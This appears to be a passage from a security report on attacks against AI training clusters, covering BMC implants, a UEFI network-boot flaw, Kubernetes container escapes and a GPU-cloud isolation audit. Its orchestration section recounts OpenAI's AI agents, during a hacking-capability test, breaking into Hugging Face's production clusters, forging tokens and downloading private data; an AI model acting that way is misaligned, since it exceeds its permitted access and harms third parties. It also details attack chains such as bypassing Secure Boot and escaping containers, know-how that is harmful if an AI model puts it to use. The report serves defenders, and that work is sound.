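An intruder may not need to alter the firmware. Soler and Waisman added a scheduled task to a Dell controller's settings, which are stored in a separate, writable part of the flash. The task survived restarts and genuine firmware updates, and the signature check did not detect it because the firmware was unchanged. The altered settings backup described earlier works similarly on about four generations of one maker's hardware, and Moore found that a reset does not remove it.

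A rented machine can carry changes to its management controller from one customer to the next. Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro Servers Can Be Easily Backdoored After All* describes a test in which Eclypsium rented a bare-metal server from IBM, altered a controller and returned the machine for other customers to use. Such alterations remain unless the provider rewrites the controller's flash between customers.

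### Stopping and damaging machines

An intruder with accounts on many BMCs could switch off a large part of a cluster at once without any further exploit, and keep doing so until the operator regains control of the BMCs. The loss from one shutdown is mostly time, because a training run can resume from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of its state.

An intruder can also disable the BMC itself. Soler and Waisman crashed HPE's iLO 2 with a single malformed request, after which none of its services responded. Such a crash does not necessarily stop the host, but administrators lose the remote control they would use to respond to the intrusion.

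Corrupted firmware takes longer to repair. If an intruder overwrites the UEFI or BMC firmware, the server may not start, and a technician may have to rewrite the chip or replace the board. Repairing several hundred servers at once would probably require more spare parts and staff than the site has.

The evidence for lasting physical damage is weaker. IT Brew's *Remote-management chips in millions of machines have maximum severity vulnerabilities* (2023) reported that flaws in BMC firmware could allow such damage. Moore found that firmware from six makers includes commands for AMD processors that change power limits, temperature control and memory speed, and that ordinary user accounts can use them. Moore shows that the commands reach these controls, but not that they can destroy a processor. Since processors also have built-in protection against overheating, an intruder would more likely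 slow a server down than burn it out.

### From one BMC to the next

In 2018, Soler and Waisman demonstrated moving from one controller to another. They started with root access on a Dell server, whose BMC let the host install older firmware without a BMC login. They installed a version with a flaw that Dell had since fixed and used that flaw to take over the BMC. From there they relayed traffic into the management network and broke into an HPE controller through another flaw.

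Both makers have patched those flaws, but the design that made the attack useful is still common. Soler and Waisman note that companies often divide their main network into zones and then connect all the BMCs to one undivided management network. A public web server may be unable to reach a database server on the main network even though their BMCs share a network. An intruder can go from the web server to its BMC, then to the database server's BMC, and from there into the database server. runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* warns that the flaws found in 2026 may likewise let intruders bypass network boundaries.

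An intruder with root on one BMC can read its stored IPMI passwords and try them on neighbouring BMCs. If they share a password, the intruder doesn't need a second flaw to get in. In Moore's data, one password that an organisation had chosen appeared in 1,083 records. Moore recommends a different username and password for each device, and a separate virtual network for each BMC so that one compromised controller cannot contact another.

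AI clusters have many controllers to separate. NVIDIA's reference design for 576 DGX B300 servers puts 1,728 BMCs on the out-of-band network, three per server. If nothing restricts traffic between them, one compromised BMC could attack all the others, and a tenant who broke out of a rented server could reach other tenants' machines.

### Weights and training runs in a GPU cluster

None of these researchers tried to steal model weights, so their consequences for a GPU cluster are largely a matter of inference.

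Weights in storage are probably the easier target. An intruder who restarts a server with an altered operating system can use whatever access that server has to the cluster's shared storage, after finding the server's credentials on its disk or in its boot image. Encrypting the storage does not help if the server normally receives the key. Stealing the weights would be harder at a site that issues credentials only after verifying a server's software.

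The restart stops any job on that server, which should attract attention, but staff might take one unexplained restart for a routine fault because hardware in large clusters fails often and management software may restart the job automatically. The altered server would then return to work under the intruder's control, and the weights of the next model it ran would pass through it.

Direct memory access could copy weights without a restart, but only from host memory. Weights may pass through host memory on their way from storage, and then stay mostly in GPU memory while the model runs. The four-gibibyte limit on older ASPEED chips also puts most of an AI server's memory out of reach. An intruder using the BMC this way is therefore more likely to find passwords and storage keys than a complete large model.

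A BMC can also give an intruder a route to the GPUs' own management hardware. Servers built on NVIDIA's HGX design have an additional controller for the GPU board, the HGX Management Controller. NVD's *CVE-2024-0114 Detail* describes a flaw in systems with eight Hopper GPUs that may let someone with administrator access to the BMC gain it on this controller too. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23337* (2025) describes the same kind of flaw in the newer GB200, GB300 and B300 systems. Both entries list code execution, data tampering and information disclosure among the possible effects. Neither mentions GPU memory, so they do not show that an intruder could read model weights there, and disruption of the GPUs seems more likely.

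The DPUs in a DGX B300 carry storage traffic, so an intruder who controls one might copy weights as the server loads them, unless the traffic is encrypted before it reaches the DPU.

According to NVIDIA's *SoC Management Interface (RShim)*, a host processor or BMC can install a BlueField DPU's software, reset its processor cores and read its logs. NVIDIA's *Redfish NIC Subsystem Management* explains how to use the DPU's own BMC to set a BlueField-3's mode of operation and the host's rights over the card. An intruder with administrator rights on that BMC might therefore undo the zero-trust setup that stops a tenant from accessing the DPU's management functions.

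Installing altered software on the DPU is harder. NVIDIA's *Bug Fixes History* says a DPU halts the installation if its BMC sends an image that fails authentication. It also lists a bug, fixed in version 25.07, that left the recovery route locked afterwards. On older versions, an intruder might have used this bug to put a DPU out of service. An intruder can also attack a BlueField-3 without going through any BMC. Cyber Security News' *NVIDIA BlueField Vulnerability Enables Code Execution Attacks* reports a critical flaw from July 2026 in the component that presents virtual network devices.

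An intruder would most likely need root on a host to corrupt a training run in a chosen way, because root gives access to the training program, its data and its checkpoints. Slowing a run takes much less access, since the intruder could lower a server's power limit from the BMC if the server accepts the AMD commands Moore found. The operator would see only a slow machine, but one such server can delay hundreds of others, because the servers in a large run regularly wait for one another to exchange results.

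## How can a server be attacked while it boots over the network?

An intruder may be able to take over a host without going through its BMC. When a server boots over the network, its UEFI firmware fetches an operating system from another machine and must process whatever traffic arrives in the meantime. In October 2026 TianoCore, the open-source project that maintains EDK II, published an advisory about CVE-2026-97631, a critical flaw in the network-boot code. The flaw allows an attacker without a password to run code on a server before its operating system starts.

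### Why firmware handles network traffic

Large clusters rely on network boot long after the first installation. MadRobot's *An unreleased Anthropic AI found an 18-year-old hole in the firmware* (2026) reports that data centres also use it to recover servers and to reimage them, for example when the tenant changes. Reimaging replaces the software on the disk with a fresh copy. Many servers try network boot first whenever they power on.

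A network boot usually takes several stages, as the security company Quarkslab explains in *PixieFail*, its report on earlier flaws in the same code. In outline:

1. The firmware starts the network card and sends out a request for an address.
2. A machine on the network replies with an address and the location of a boot program.
3. The firmware downloads the program, checks its signature if Secure Boot is on, and runs it.
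4. The program fetches the operating system and starts it.

For the first three steps, the firmware needs its own network code for assigning addresses, transferring files and handling errors. This code does some of the same work as the network code in Linux, but without an operating system's defences. The host's firewall has not started, so it cannot drop unexpected packets, and the host's security software cannot record them. Standard network boot also gives the firmware no way to verify who sent a reply, so it has to read replies from unverified senders, and a mistake in the code that reads them can be enough for an attack.

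### A wrong length

CVE-2026-97631 is a vulnerability in EDK II's PXE driver, the part of the firmware that carries out a network boot. While the driver waits for its files, it also accepts ICMP error messages, which network equipment uses to report problems such as an undeliverable packet. Any router along the way may need to send one, so ICMP does not authenticate the sender.

The driver copies each error message into a fixed-size buffer but miscalculates the length, so an oversized message overflows the buffer. NVIDIA's researchers found the same kind of memory error in the login code of AMI's BMC firmware.

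The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) reports that Google and the AI company Anthropic traced the faulty calculation back to April 2008. Early coverage called the flaw 16 years old because developers had carried it into the code for IPv6, the newer version of the internet's addressing system, in November 2010. Attackers can exploit it during network boot over either IPv4 or IPv6, so disabling only one does not prevent an attack.

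Faisal's *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware* (2026) reports that every EDK II release from April 2008 until the repair contained the flaw. EconoTimes' *EDK II PXE Vulnerability Carries Critical 9.5 CVSS 4.0 Score* (2026) reports that TianoCore's advisory lists the development code of 14 September 2026 as affected, which an operator could misread as meaning that older servers are safe. A server whose firmware includes this driver probably has the flaw unless its maker has specifically fixed it.

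Over those years maintainers revised the code four times, and security auditors reviewed it. Several projects also tested it by fuzzing, feeding it large amounts of malformed input to see whether it crashed. All of them missed the error. The package that contains the driver, NetworkPkg, has had no designated maintainer since mid-2023, and in February 2026 TianoCore ranked it the most urgent of its unmaintained packages.

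### What the attacker needs

TianoCore rates the flaw's severity at 9.5 out of 10. This score does not measure how likely an attack is, and an attacker has to meet two conditions to fully exploit the flaw.

The attacker must be able to send packets to the server during the short period when it boots over the network. How hard this is depends on the site. In NVIDIA's reference design for DGX B300 clusters, one network carries both provisioning and user access, so someone who has broken into a user's account may already be able to reach booting servers, unless the switches block that traffic. Timing is less of an obstacle where every restart begins with a network boot, as under Infra Controller. The attacker can wait for a restart, or cause one with an account on the server's BMC.

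To run code after the overflow, the attacker must also know which build of the firmware the server uses, because code and data sit at different places in memory in different builds. An attacker who has identified the build can usually download a copy and study it. A BMC account would also help the attacker identify the build, because management software can read firmware versions through Redfish.

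An attacker who doesn't know the build can still crash the server, which stops it from booting. In a large cluster, hundreds of servers may boot at about the same time after a power cut or planned maintenance, and an attacker on the provisioning network could keep many of them offline. Staff might at first mistake the failures for a fault in the boot server.

### Getting past Secure Boot

Secure Boot's signature check runs in firmware. UEFI drivers generally share one address space and have the same privileges, so an intruder who takes over the network driver can alter the code that checks signatures.

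Google's firmware security team demonstrated this attack in a laboratory test. According to The Hacker News, the team's attack code first repaired the memory that the overflow had damaged, so that the machine would not crash. It then changed the firmware's signature checks. Dan Holmes-Mitra, an engineer at Google, wrote that "the firmware booted an unsigned OS image without complaint". Secure Boot was still switched on, so an operator who checked only that setting would not have noticed the attack.

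CVE-2026-97631 gives an intruder more than the virtual-CD method described earlier, because it lets someone without a BMC account start an operating system they have altered, even with Secure Boot on.

In Google's test, the bypass worked on firmware the team had been able to study. An attacker would probably have to adapt the code for each build, and the test does not show how much work that takes.

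Lasting access would also take more work. The test appears to have changed only the copy of the firmware running in memory. If so, a restart would load the original from flash. The intruder would then have to write an implant into the flash, which many servers lock before they boot, or repeat the attack at each start. Repeating it is practical only for someone who keeps access to the provisioning network.

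### Discovery and repair

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Google finds the flaw with a review system built on its Gemini models |
| Early September | An unreleased Anthropic research model finds it independently |
| 15 October | TianoCore merges a fix into EDK II |
| 22 October | TianoCore publishes its advisory |
| 11–13 November | Dates of HPE's fixed firmware builds |

Before an engineer sees the results, Google's system compares possible flaws, removes duplicates and tests whether an attacker could reach the faulty code. Anthropic's model worked from the source code alone, without crash reports or testing tools. It also wrote a fix, versions of the fix for older releases, tests, and rules for detecting attacks. Anthropic's researchers checked this work before sending the fix to TianoCore's maintainers. Since two companies found the flaw separately within about four months,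 someone else with a capable model may have found it too.

The flaw became public before most servers had a fix. ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026) describes it as having leaked. HPE released its fixed builds about three weeks after the advisory, going by the dates in AIAIAI.FYI's *Google and Anthropic AI models find 18-year-old EDK II flaw* (2026). Until then, HPE customers could protect their servers only by limiting network boot or access to it.

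Server makers were still releasing updates model by model in early December. MadRobot reports that Anthropic is working with several of them, including Supermicro. In *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026), Anthropic warns that the fix could take months to reach machines in use. Like AMI's fix for MegaRAC, it has to pass through each server maker first.

As of 2 December, nobody had reported a real attack using the flaw, according to ThreatRoundup, and CISA had not added it to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. Exploit code was reportedly available in three public repositories, which may be why Harper (2026), in *Critical UEFI Flaw Exposes Millions Of Servers To Hijacking Threat*, described an exploit as "in circulation" in late October. Code can circulate without anyone using it in an attack, and a program that only crashes servers would be much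 easier to write than one that takes them over.

The lack of reported attacks is only mildly reassuring, because an intruder who used the flaw would act before the operating system starts logging, and a failed attempt would look like a server that did not boot.

### PixieFail, the earlier warning

Quarkslab had already disclosed nine flaws in NetworkPkg's IPv6 code in January 2024, under the name PixieFail. Depending on the flaw, an attacker could crash a booting server, read data from its memory, run code on it, or redirect it by giving it false network addresses. For most of these attacks, the attacker had to be on the same local network, but some could be launched from outside it.

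According to SecurityWeek, Quarkslab found the nine flaws during what it called a "cursory inspection". Two are in the code that requests an IPv6 address. In one, the firmware makes an arithmetic error while processing an address offer. In the other, an overlong identifier overflows a buffer. An attacker exploits such flaws by posing as the machine that hands out addresses, whereas exploiting CVE-2026-97631 takes only an error message.

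PixieFail affected only IPv6, so a site that booted its servers over IPv4 could avoid it by leaving IPv6 boot switched off. This does not protect against the new flaw.

Firmware makers share EDK II code widely. Quarkslab, for example, listed AMI, Insyde, Phoenix Technologies, Microsoft and Arm among the companies whose firmware used the same module. PixieFail showed in 2024 that NetworkPkg needed a thorough review, but the package had already lost its maintainer, and the faulty length calculation stayed in it for almost three more years.

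### Protecting the boot process

The permanent fix is a firmware update from the server maker. Operators can often install it through the BMC, without first booting the server over an exposed network. For servers that have no update yet, CERT/CC's advice on PixieFail also applies to CVE-2026-97631. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability disclosure, recommended turning off network boot where it is unused and otherwise restricting it to an isolated network.

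**A separate provisioning network** keeps most attackers from reaching a server while it boots. The operator connects the server to a network that carries only installation traffic, and moves it to its working network once the operating system is running. The move can be automatic, because switches can change a port's virtual network without recabling. Users' login machines and running jobs should have no route to the provisioning network.

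Isolation is weaker if all booting servers can contact one another, because a server that a previous tenant has tampered with could attack its neighbours while the operator reimages it. The switches should let each booting server communicate only with the boot server and the few other services it needs, and block traffic from any machine impersonating them. At sites that use DPUs, each DPU could apply the same rule to its host. The DPUs may need similar protection, since Infra Controller also installs DPU software over the network and their start-up firmware may contain the same code.

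These measures still leave the boot server exposed. An intruder who controls it can reach every server that boots from it and knows when each one will do so. Signing the boot images doesn't prevent this, because the attack takes place before the firmware checks a signature.

**Turning off network boot** removes the exposure while it is off. It suits servers that start from their own disks and rarely need reinstalling. Moving network boot to the end of the boot order is not enough, because a server that fails to start from its disk will then try the network. Operators who reinstall servers often could turn it on only for each reinstallation, but this adds a step every time and does not work with software that expects a network boot at every start.

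The setting also depends on the security of the BMC, because an intruder with enough rights there may be able to turn network boot back on and restart the server. An operator who relies on the setting should check it regularly and investigate any change that staff did not make.

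## How do intrusions into the orchestration layer work?

Once a server has started, the orchestration layer decides which programs run on it. An intruder who controls this layer can run code on every server in the cluster without touching their firmware. The intruder usually starts inside one workload, such as a web service or a rented container. From there, the intruder can steal credentials that the workload can read, escape from the container to its server, and take over accounts with unnecessary rights, one of which may eventually give administrator rights over the whole cluster. The order of these steps varies, and an intruder who finds a powerful credential early can skip the others.

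In Kubernetes, containers run in pods, groups of one or more containers that share a server. People and programs control the cluster by sending requests to a central service called the API server. Each pod has an identity, called its service account, and usually carries a token that proves this identity to the API server. Roles define what each account may do.

The right to create pods is especially powerful because whoever creates a pod chooses the program it runs and can request a privileged pod, which has nearly all the rights of root on the server. An operator can set an admission policy that rejects requests for privileged pods, even from accounts allowed to create pods.

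### The dataset that ran code

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported on 16 July that someone had broken into part of its production systems. OpenAI (2026) then disclosed that its own AI agents had carried out the intrusion while it was testing their hacking abilities. On 27 July, Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) gave a technical timeline.

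The intruder got in through the programs that process uploaded datasets. These programs, called workers, ran in pods on Hugging Face's production Kubernetes cluster. A dataset can include instructions for loading its data, so the workers ran strangers' instructions inside that cluster.

Hugging Face's summary, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), describes two flaws in the workers. One let a dataset name files on the worker's own disk as its data, and the worker returned their contents. This gave the intruder the worker's source code and its environment (the settings a program receives when it starts), which included passwords and tokens. The other let a dataset's configuration run code on the worker.

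Hugging Face had a filter that limited which web addresses a dataset could point to. According to Hatagale's *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, the filter stopped an early attempt to make a worker contact an internal cloud service, but it did not check local files. The intruder could publish the malicious datasets through other people's accounts. According to OpenAI's later technical report, the intruder found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset and eventually ran code on 41 workers.

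### From a pod to root on the server

The intruder then needed more rights than a worker had. Hugging Face's servers were virtual machines in Amazon's cloud, where each machine can fetch its own temporary credentials from an internal metadata service. The pods could also reach this service. With code running on a worker, the intruder no longer had to get past the web-address filter and could collect the credentials of the server hosting that worker.

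noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* explains how the intruder used those credentials to pose as the server and request tokens for other service accounts. One useful account belonged to the storage driver, a program that attaches disks to pods. Its role let it create pods anywhere in the cluster, Hatagale writes, which is far more than attaching disks should require.

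No admission policy rejected privileged pods or pods that mounted the server's own disk. The intruder created a privileged pod with that disk mounted, which gave root on the server, and then spread to eleven servers using pods that were automatically recreated when deleted. An admission policy against such pods would have blocked this step even though the storage driver's role was too broad.

OpenAI describes a different route to root. It reports that the intruder entered an already privileged workload and only later created a new privileged pod, in another cluster. Several attempts ran in parallel, so the two companies may be describing different attempts. OpenAI confirms root access on "at least one" production server, which is consistent with the higher figure.

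One attempt in OpenAI's report shows how much an account's permissions matter. It obtained a server's temporary credentials in much the same way, but they only allowed it to read information about that server and its pod. Kubernetes refused its requests for wider listings and for stored secrets.

### Escaping through a flaw

The intruder at Hugging Face escaped the container using functions that Kubernetes provides. A flaw in the software that sets up containers can also allow an escape, even where the cluster's rules forbid privileged pods.

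The NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to a server's GPUs, had such a flaw, CVE-2025-23266, which the security company Wiz named NVIDIAScape. While a container starts, the toolkit runs a helper program as root on the host. The helper accepted settings from the container's image, including one that tells a program to load extra code. An attacker could prepare an image that made the helper run the attacker's code as root, outside the container. The attacker needed only permission to start a container from an image of their choice, which many GPU clouds give every customer. NVIDIA fixed the flaw in version 1.17.8 by no longer passing these settings to the helper.

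Some providers had not installed the fix a year later. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) describes tests by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that rates GPU clouds. SemiAnalysis built a container image that records whether the helper has loaded the image's code. At several providers, that code escaped from the container and gained root access to the host machine.

That machine was itself a virtual machine, and the testers did not try to break out of it. A customer who escaped would still have needed another flaw to reach customers in other virtual machines on the same server. The testers also say they broke out of virtual machines elsewhere in their testing, but give far less detail.

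At another provider, they found an old version of Docker, a common program for running containers. The version is in the range affected by CVE-2026-41567, a high-severity flaw in Docker's file-copying command that can let a malicious container run code as root on the host. The published evidence is a version number, which is weaker than a demonstration of a working escape from a container.

### One credential for several clusters

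Root on a server gave the intruder at Hugging Face access to everything running on it, but the intruder used stored credentials to spread to other clusters. Kubernetes keeps passwords and keys in objects called secrets. According to Hatagale, the intruder read one secret that held 136 keys, including a credential for the company's access broker, a service through which staff and programs connect to its clusters.

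Hugging Face had set up the broker with one credential shared across clusters, and had mistakenly put the credential's account in a group with unrestricted administrator rights. According to noze, the intruder used the credential at 22:43 UTC on 11 July. According to Hatagale, the intruder gained administrator rights on two clusters within a second. This step exploited no software flaw, and the separation between the clusters did not protect them because the credential worked on all of them.

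The companies' accounts differ on how far the intrusion spread. Hugging Face reported movement into "several internal clusters". OpenAI reported administrator-level access to one connected cluster and a privileged pod in another. It said the intruder used the administrator-level access only to take an inventory, and that the broker listed about 54 clusters. The intruder may therefore have been able to enter many more clusters than it did, although a listed cluster would not necessarily have accepted the credential.

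OpenAI puts the time from running code in a single pod to administrator and host access across multiple clusters at under 13 hours.

Other secrets gave the intruder access to systems outside Kubernetes. The intruder found the private key Hugging Face used to sign its identity tokens, and could then forge valid tokens instead of stealing them. OpenAI reports that the intruder used one forged token to download a 731-megabyte private file from a user's account. With a stolen key for Hugging Face's virtual private network, the intruder connected an outside machine to the company's internal network and bypassed restrictions on its code repositories.

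SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* concludes that the intruder relied mainly on exposed service credentials once able to run code. The timeline supports this. The intruder needed flaws in the dataset workers to get in, but most of the later steps used valid credentials with too many rights.

### Detection and containment

Hugging Face's security tools detected the intrusion, but the company was slow to react. The tools produced several signals, and a system that uses a language model to sort alerts flagged the compromise. Hatagale writes that the system connected the signals but did not raise the alert's priority or page the staff on call. noze thinks the signals were not connected during the attack. Both agree that the alert's priority was too low.

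The delay mattered because the intruder was most active over a weekend. noze counts 7,677 of the roughly 17,600 recorded actions on Saturday 11 July. Hugging Face's security team cut off the intruder's network access on Monday 13 July. It has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week.

The intruder's communications were hard to block because they passed through ordinary public websites and through datasets on Hugging Face itself, so the intruder could switch to another channel for commands and stolen data when one closed. To remove the intruder, Hugging Face closed the two entry routes, rebuilt the compromised servers, replaced the affected credentials and introduced stricter admission rules. It also stopped pods from reaching the cloud metadata service.

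Before replacing the credentials, Hugging Face had to find out which ones the intruder had taken. The intruder had compressed and scrambled the stolen data, and a plain search of the logs found only about a quarter of the secrets. The company first tried to analyse the logs with commercial AI models, but they refused because the material looked like an attack. It then ran GLM-5.2, an openly downloadable model, on its own servers, which also avoided sending the stolen credentials outside the company.

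Such an intrusion leaves traces in several systems. The security-software company Elastic matched each stage to the records that could reveal it. Server monitoring shows a dataset worker unexpectedly opening a command shell. The Kubernetes audit log records requests for tokens, reads of many secrets and new privileged pods, while the cloud provider's log shows a server's credentials being used from an unfamiliar location. Elastic replayed the intrusion with mock data, so its work shows where to look but does not prove that its products would have caught the intruder in time.

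Hugging Face found that the intruder accessed no customer content except five datasets, apparently connected with the test the agents were taking. It found no tampering with public models or datasets, and verified that its published software was clean. According to OpenAI's later report, the intruder also downloaded four private code repositories.

The accounts are harder to reconcile on changes to Hugging Face's code. According to noze, Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised changes in its repositories. OpenAI reports that the intruder modified a private repository, proposed merging the change and triggered an automated test run, before the proposal was closed and its branch deleted. Hugging Face may have meant that no change remained. Neither company reports that altered code reached production.

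Both accounts come from companies with an interest in how the incident is seen. But Hugging Face worked from its own logs and from records it recovered on a machine the intruder had used, while OpenAI could also examine its own systems. The accounts agree on the entry route, the stolen broker credential and the speed of the spread, so those points are fairly reliable.

### An audit of GPU clouds

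Hugging Face was defending its own clusters against an outsider. A GPU cloud also has to protect its customers from one another, and any of them may start with a legitimate account inside the cluster. SemiAnalysis extensively tested 32 clusters from 25 providers between April and July 2026 to see how well they provide this protection.

Its team worked mostly from a customer's position. They compared software versions with public security notices, checked settings and interviewed providers and their customers. They did not look for new vulnerabilities. Nanos and colleagues report that they could nevertheless see information about other tenants through several kinds of mistake:

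- BMC networks that tenants could reach
- ordinary cluster networks with no separation between tenants
- missing or wrong keys on InfiniBand networks
- storage systems that did not enforce access rules
- monitoring dashboards with too many rights

An open BMC network is potentially the most serious of these, because it exposes the login flaws described earlier to every customer, but the paper does not describe an attack on a BMC.

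One provider's dashboard gave each customer charts of their own machines, but the key it used to fetch the data could read every customer's records. The testers used this key to query the monitoring database directly. They saw how busy other customers' GPUs were, how much storage they used, and the names of their projects and workloads. The customers included banks, telecoms companies and a national intelligence agency. This information would help an intruder choose a target, although it did not give access to the customers' models or data.

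The most serious finding was at a provider that used vCluster, a program that gives each tenant what looks like a separate Kubernetes cluster. Tenants shared both servers and parts of the real control plane, although vCluster's documentation advises giving each tenant private servers. The shared software was more than two years out of date, and the network rules did not properly separate tenants. The kubelet, which Kubernetes uses to control each server, was also reachable from the public internet.

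Together these mistakes gave the team three possible ways to steal another tenant's credentials and run code in that tenant's workloads. The team built one of these attacks in an afternoon. The provider set up a second account so the team could demonstrate the attack on a tenant of their own. The provider fixed the problem after a few months of reminders, mainly by upgrading vCluster and following its recommendations.

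One of the provider's real customers sold access to AI models from the same infrastructure. An intruder using this method might have read the prompts people sent to those models or changed the replies. Altered replies can be dangerous because some coding assistants run the commands they receive without asking the user.

SemiAnalysis sells research on this industry, and the providers supplied the clusters it tested. The sample excludes providers that refused, and those that took part may have prepared their machines with unusual care or haste. It therefore cannot establish how common each failure is across GPU clouds, and the individual cases do not support the "most" in the article's title. They do show that such failures existed at working providers, and that known flaws and ordinary mistakes were enough to cross from one tenant to another.

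Even a single provider's result may not apply to all its systems. In the Kubernetes environment of Microsoft's Azure cloud, the container software that the auditors checked met the minimum versions, but the NVIDIA driver was too old.

### Keys on the InfiniBand network

Separation on InfiniBand depends on several keys, each with a different purpose.

| Key | What it protects |
|---|---|
| Partition key (P_Key) | Which devices can see each other |
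| Management key (M_Key) | Changes to a device's configuration |
| Subnet administration key (SA_Key) | Sensitive changes to the network's records, such as adding or removing an entry |
| Vendor key (VS_Key) | Access through the manufacturer's diagnostic tools |

If partition keys are wrong, tenants may be able to see or contact one another's servers. If no management key is set, a tenant's server could try to reconfigure network devices, and the devices would have no key to check the request against.

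Nanos and colleagues describe one provider that had created a separate partition for its customer but left the default partition active. The provider had also not properly configured the subnet administration key. Using standard diagnostic software, the testers could list 532 server names and network endpoints, including those of other customers. They stopped there and told the provider, so the case shows that information was exposed but does not show an attack on those machines.

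Another provider had set no management key. It said it had not finished preparing the cluster because it was rushing to hand over the machines. The testers' four servers were in their own partition but also in the default one, which contained every server on the network. The testers could find 80 machines, but their own four could not contact each other over InfiniBand in a basic test. The fault was easy to notice here because it also broke the customer's network. Customers have much less reason to check the keys when a cluster works normally.

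In the same cluster, the provider's administrative key gave root access to every server without a password, so anyone who stole it would not have needed to escape from a container or attack the InfiniBand network.

SemiAnalysis also reports that the provider's marketing team twice asked it to remove or reword an earlier finding of visible endpoints, based on a test in November 2025. The team argued that the finding could damage the brand and that engineers had since fixed the keys. SemiAnalysis kept the finding and corrected the date of the test. Other reviewers might agree to such requests, so a customer who relies on published reviews may not hear about every such case.

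### From orchestration down to firmware

Some orchestration software manages firmware as well as workloads. An intruder who misuses this software can reach a server's BMC or network card even if the management network blocks direct access.

The flaw mentioned earlier in Ironic, OpenStack's installation program, worked in this way. Engineers at Red Hat and Ericsson found it, and OpenStack published it as CVE-2026-54423 on 8 July 2026. Ironic has a function for sending raw IPMI commands, which it passes to the BMC as the user wrote them. One interface to this function was open only to system administrators, but Ironic also accepted the function as a deployment step, so users allowed to install a server could use it too. Users who could start cleaning or servicing jobs with steps of their choice could also use it.

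The attacker needed no network path to the BMC because Ironic already had one. Isolating the management network would not have helped, since the BMC received the command from a machine it had to trust. With raw commands, an attacker might be able to change accounts or boot settings, as described earlier, depending on what the BMC accepts and what Ironic's account is allowed to do.

To exploit the flaw, an attacker must be able to deploy servers directly through Ironic, whereas tenants of many OpenStack clouds order machines through another service. The advisory describes commands only to the BMC of the server being installed. The danger is greater where servers pass from one tenant to the next.

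The flaw affects Ironic from version 22.1.0 and is fixed in 29.0.6, 32.0.2, 35.0.2 and 37.0.1, depending on the release series. The fix blocks raw IPMI commands in certain provisioning methods. OpenStack warns operators who rely on such commands to check that the update does not break their procedures, and this check may delay some installations.

DPUs can create a similar route from a tenant's server. Nanos and colleagues point out that NVIDIA's BlueField cards trust the host by default, which makes little sense on bare metal. In early checks at a handful of providers, the team found at least one server where the host's management link to the DPU was open. A tenant could use that link to change the rules that separate customers' networks, or to install altered software on the card, where it would remain even after the host was reinstalled.

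The intruder at Hugging Face took over clusters without going down to this level, and neither company reports an attempt to alter firmware. At a site that owns its servers, however, a similar theft could include credentials for the installation software. An intruder who took over Ironic itself would not need CVE-2026-54423, because Ironic is already authorised to command the BMCs it manages.

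## Have management controllers been attacked, and how many are exposed?

Attackers have used BMCs to install ransomware, wipe disks and hide an implant, but few such attacks are publicly documented. As of early December 2026, there was no confirmed public report of anyone taking over a BMC in an AI cluster. The intruder at Hugging Face entered several clusters but was not reported to have used a BMC. Lava recovered the BMC passwords of two GPU servers, which is evidence of exposure but not of an intrusion.

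### Ransomware through the remote console

The JungleSec ransomware appeared in early November 2018. Paganini (2018), in *Hackers infect Linux servers with JungleSec Ransomware via IPMI Remote console*, reported that its operators were getting into servers through unsecured IPMI interfaces. The software company Kaseya warned its customers in *JungleSec Ransomware via IPMI* that machines with default IPMI passwords were vulnerable. The attackers restarted the server in single-user mode, a repair mode that can give root access without the usual login, and ran the ransomware from there. NVIDIA's researchers later did something similar in their laboratory.

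It is unclear how far JungleSec spread through BMCs. According to SystemTek's *JungleSec Ransomware*, investigators traced some infections to IPMI, but the attackers may have used different vulnerabilities in other cases. Cyware's *JungleSec ransomware found infecting systems through unsecured IPMI* found no indication of how many systems the ransomware affected. Most of these accounts draw on the same reporting by the news site BleepingComputer, so they do not confirm one another.

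Other extortionists have left their demands on the BMC itself. iTnews' *HPE servers targeted by ransomware criminals* describes an earlier campaign against servers whose iLO 4 controllers were open to the internet. An Iranian researcher posted a screenshot of a two-bitcoin demand, and others saw someone scanning the whole internet for iLO 4 interfaces.

Lava found a similar note in 2026. Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026) describes a message on an iLO 4 login page that claimed the server's data was encrypted and demanded 0.3 bitcoin. Nobody has confirmed the encryption or dated the note, which may be left over from an older campaign. But whoever left it had enough control of the BMC to change its login page. Mitchell wrote of ransomware operators leaving notes on exposed interfaces, but Help Net Security describes only one note. Techzine's *Old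 IPMI vulnerability affects over 24,000 servers* reports that Lava did not treat the note as proof of large-scale exploitation.

### An implant in HPE controllers

iLOBleed, the implant that faked firmware updates, is the clearest public case of an attacker altering a BMC's firmware. Amnpardaz, an Iranian security company, published its analysis on 28 December 2021. According to Critical Insight's *The ILOBleed Vulnerability and IPMI Network Security*, it was the first known rootkit, meaning an implant that conceals itself, in an HPE iLO controller. Amnpardaz had first seen it in 2020, and only in Iran.

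According to Moore, iLOBleed can wipe the host's disks on command. The attackers used a flaw that HP had patched four years earlier, but the owners of the infected machines had not installed the patch, according to Ars Technica's *Supermicro server motherboards can be infected with unremovable malware*. The timing would fit CVE-2017-12542, which Moore calls the most exploited iLO flaw.

Amnpardaz published checksums of the infected firmware and described visible differences in the login page, so others could check their own machines for the implant. The implant's existence and behaviour are therefore well documented, but how far it spread is not. Amnpardaz, an Iranian company, saw it only in Iran, which may partly reflect where the company's customers are.

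### The MegaRAC attacks

The exploitation of AMI's MegaRAC firmware is more recent and much less well described. CISA added CVE-2024-54085, the Redfish login bypass, to its catalogue in June 2025. At the time, Goodin (2025) reported in *Actively exploited vulnerability gives extraordinary control over server fleets* that the flaw could give attackers complete control over thousands of servers. That figure refers to servers at risk. It is not publicly known who the victims were, how many there were, or what the attackers did after getting in.

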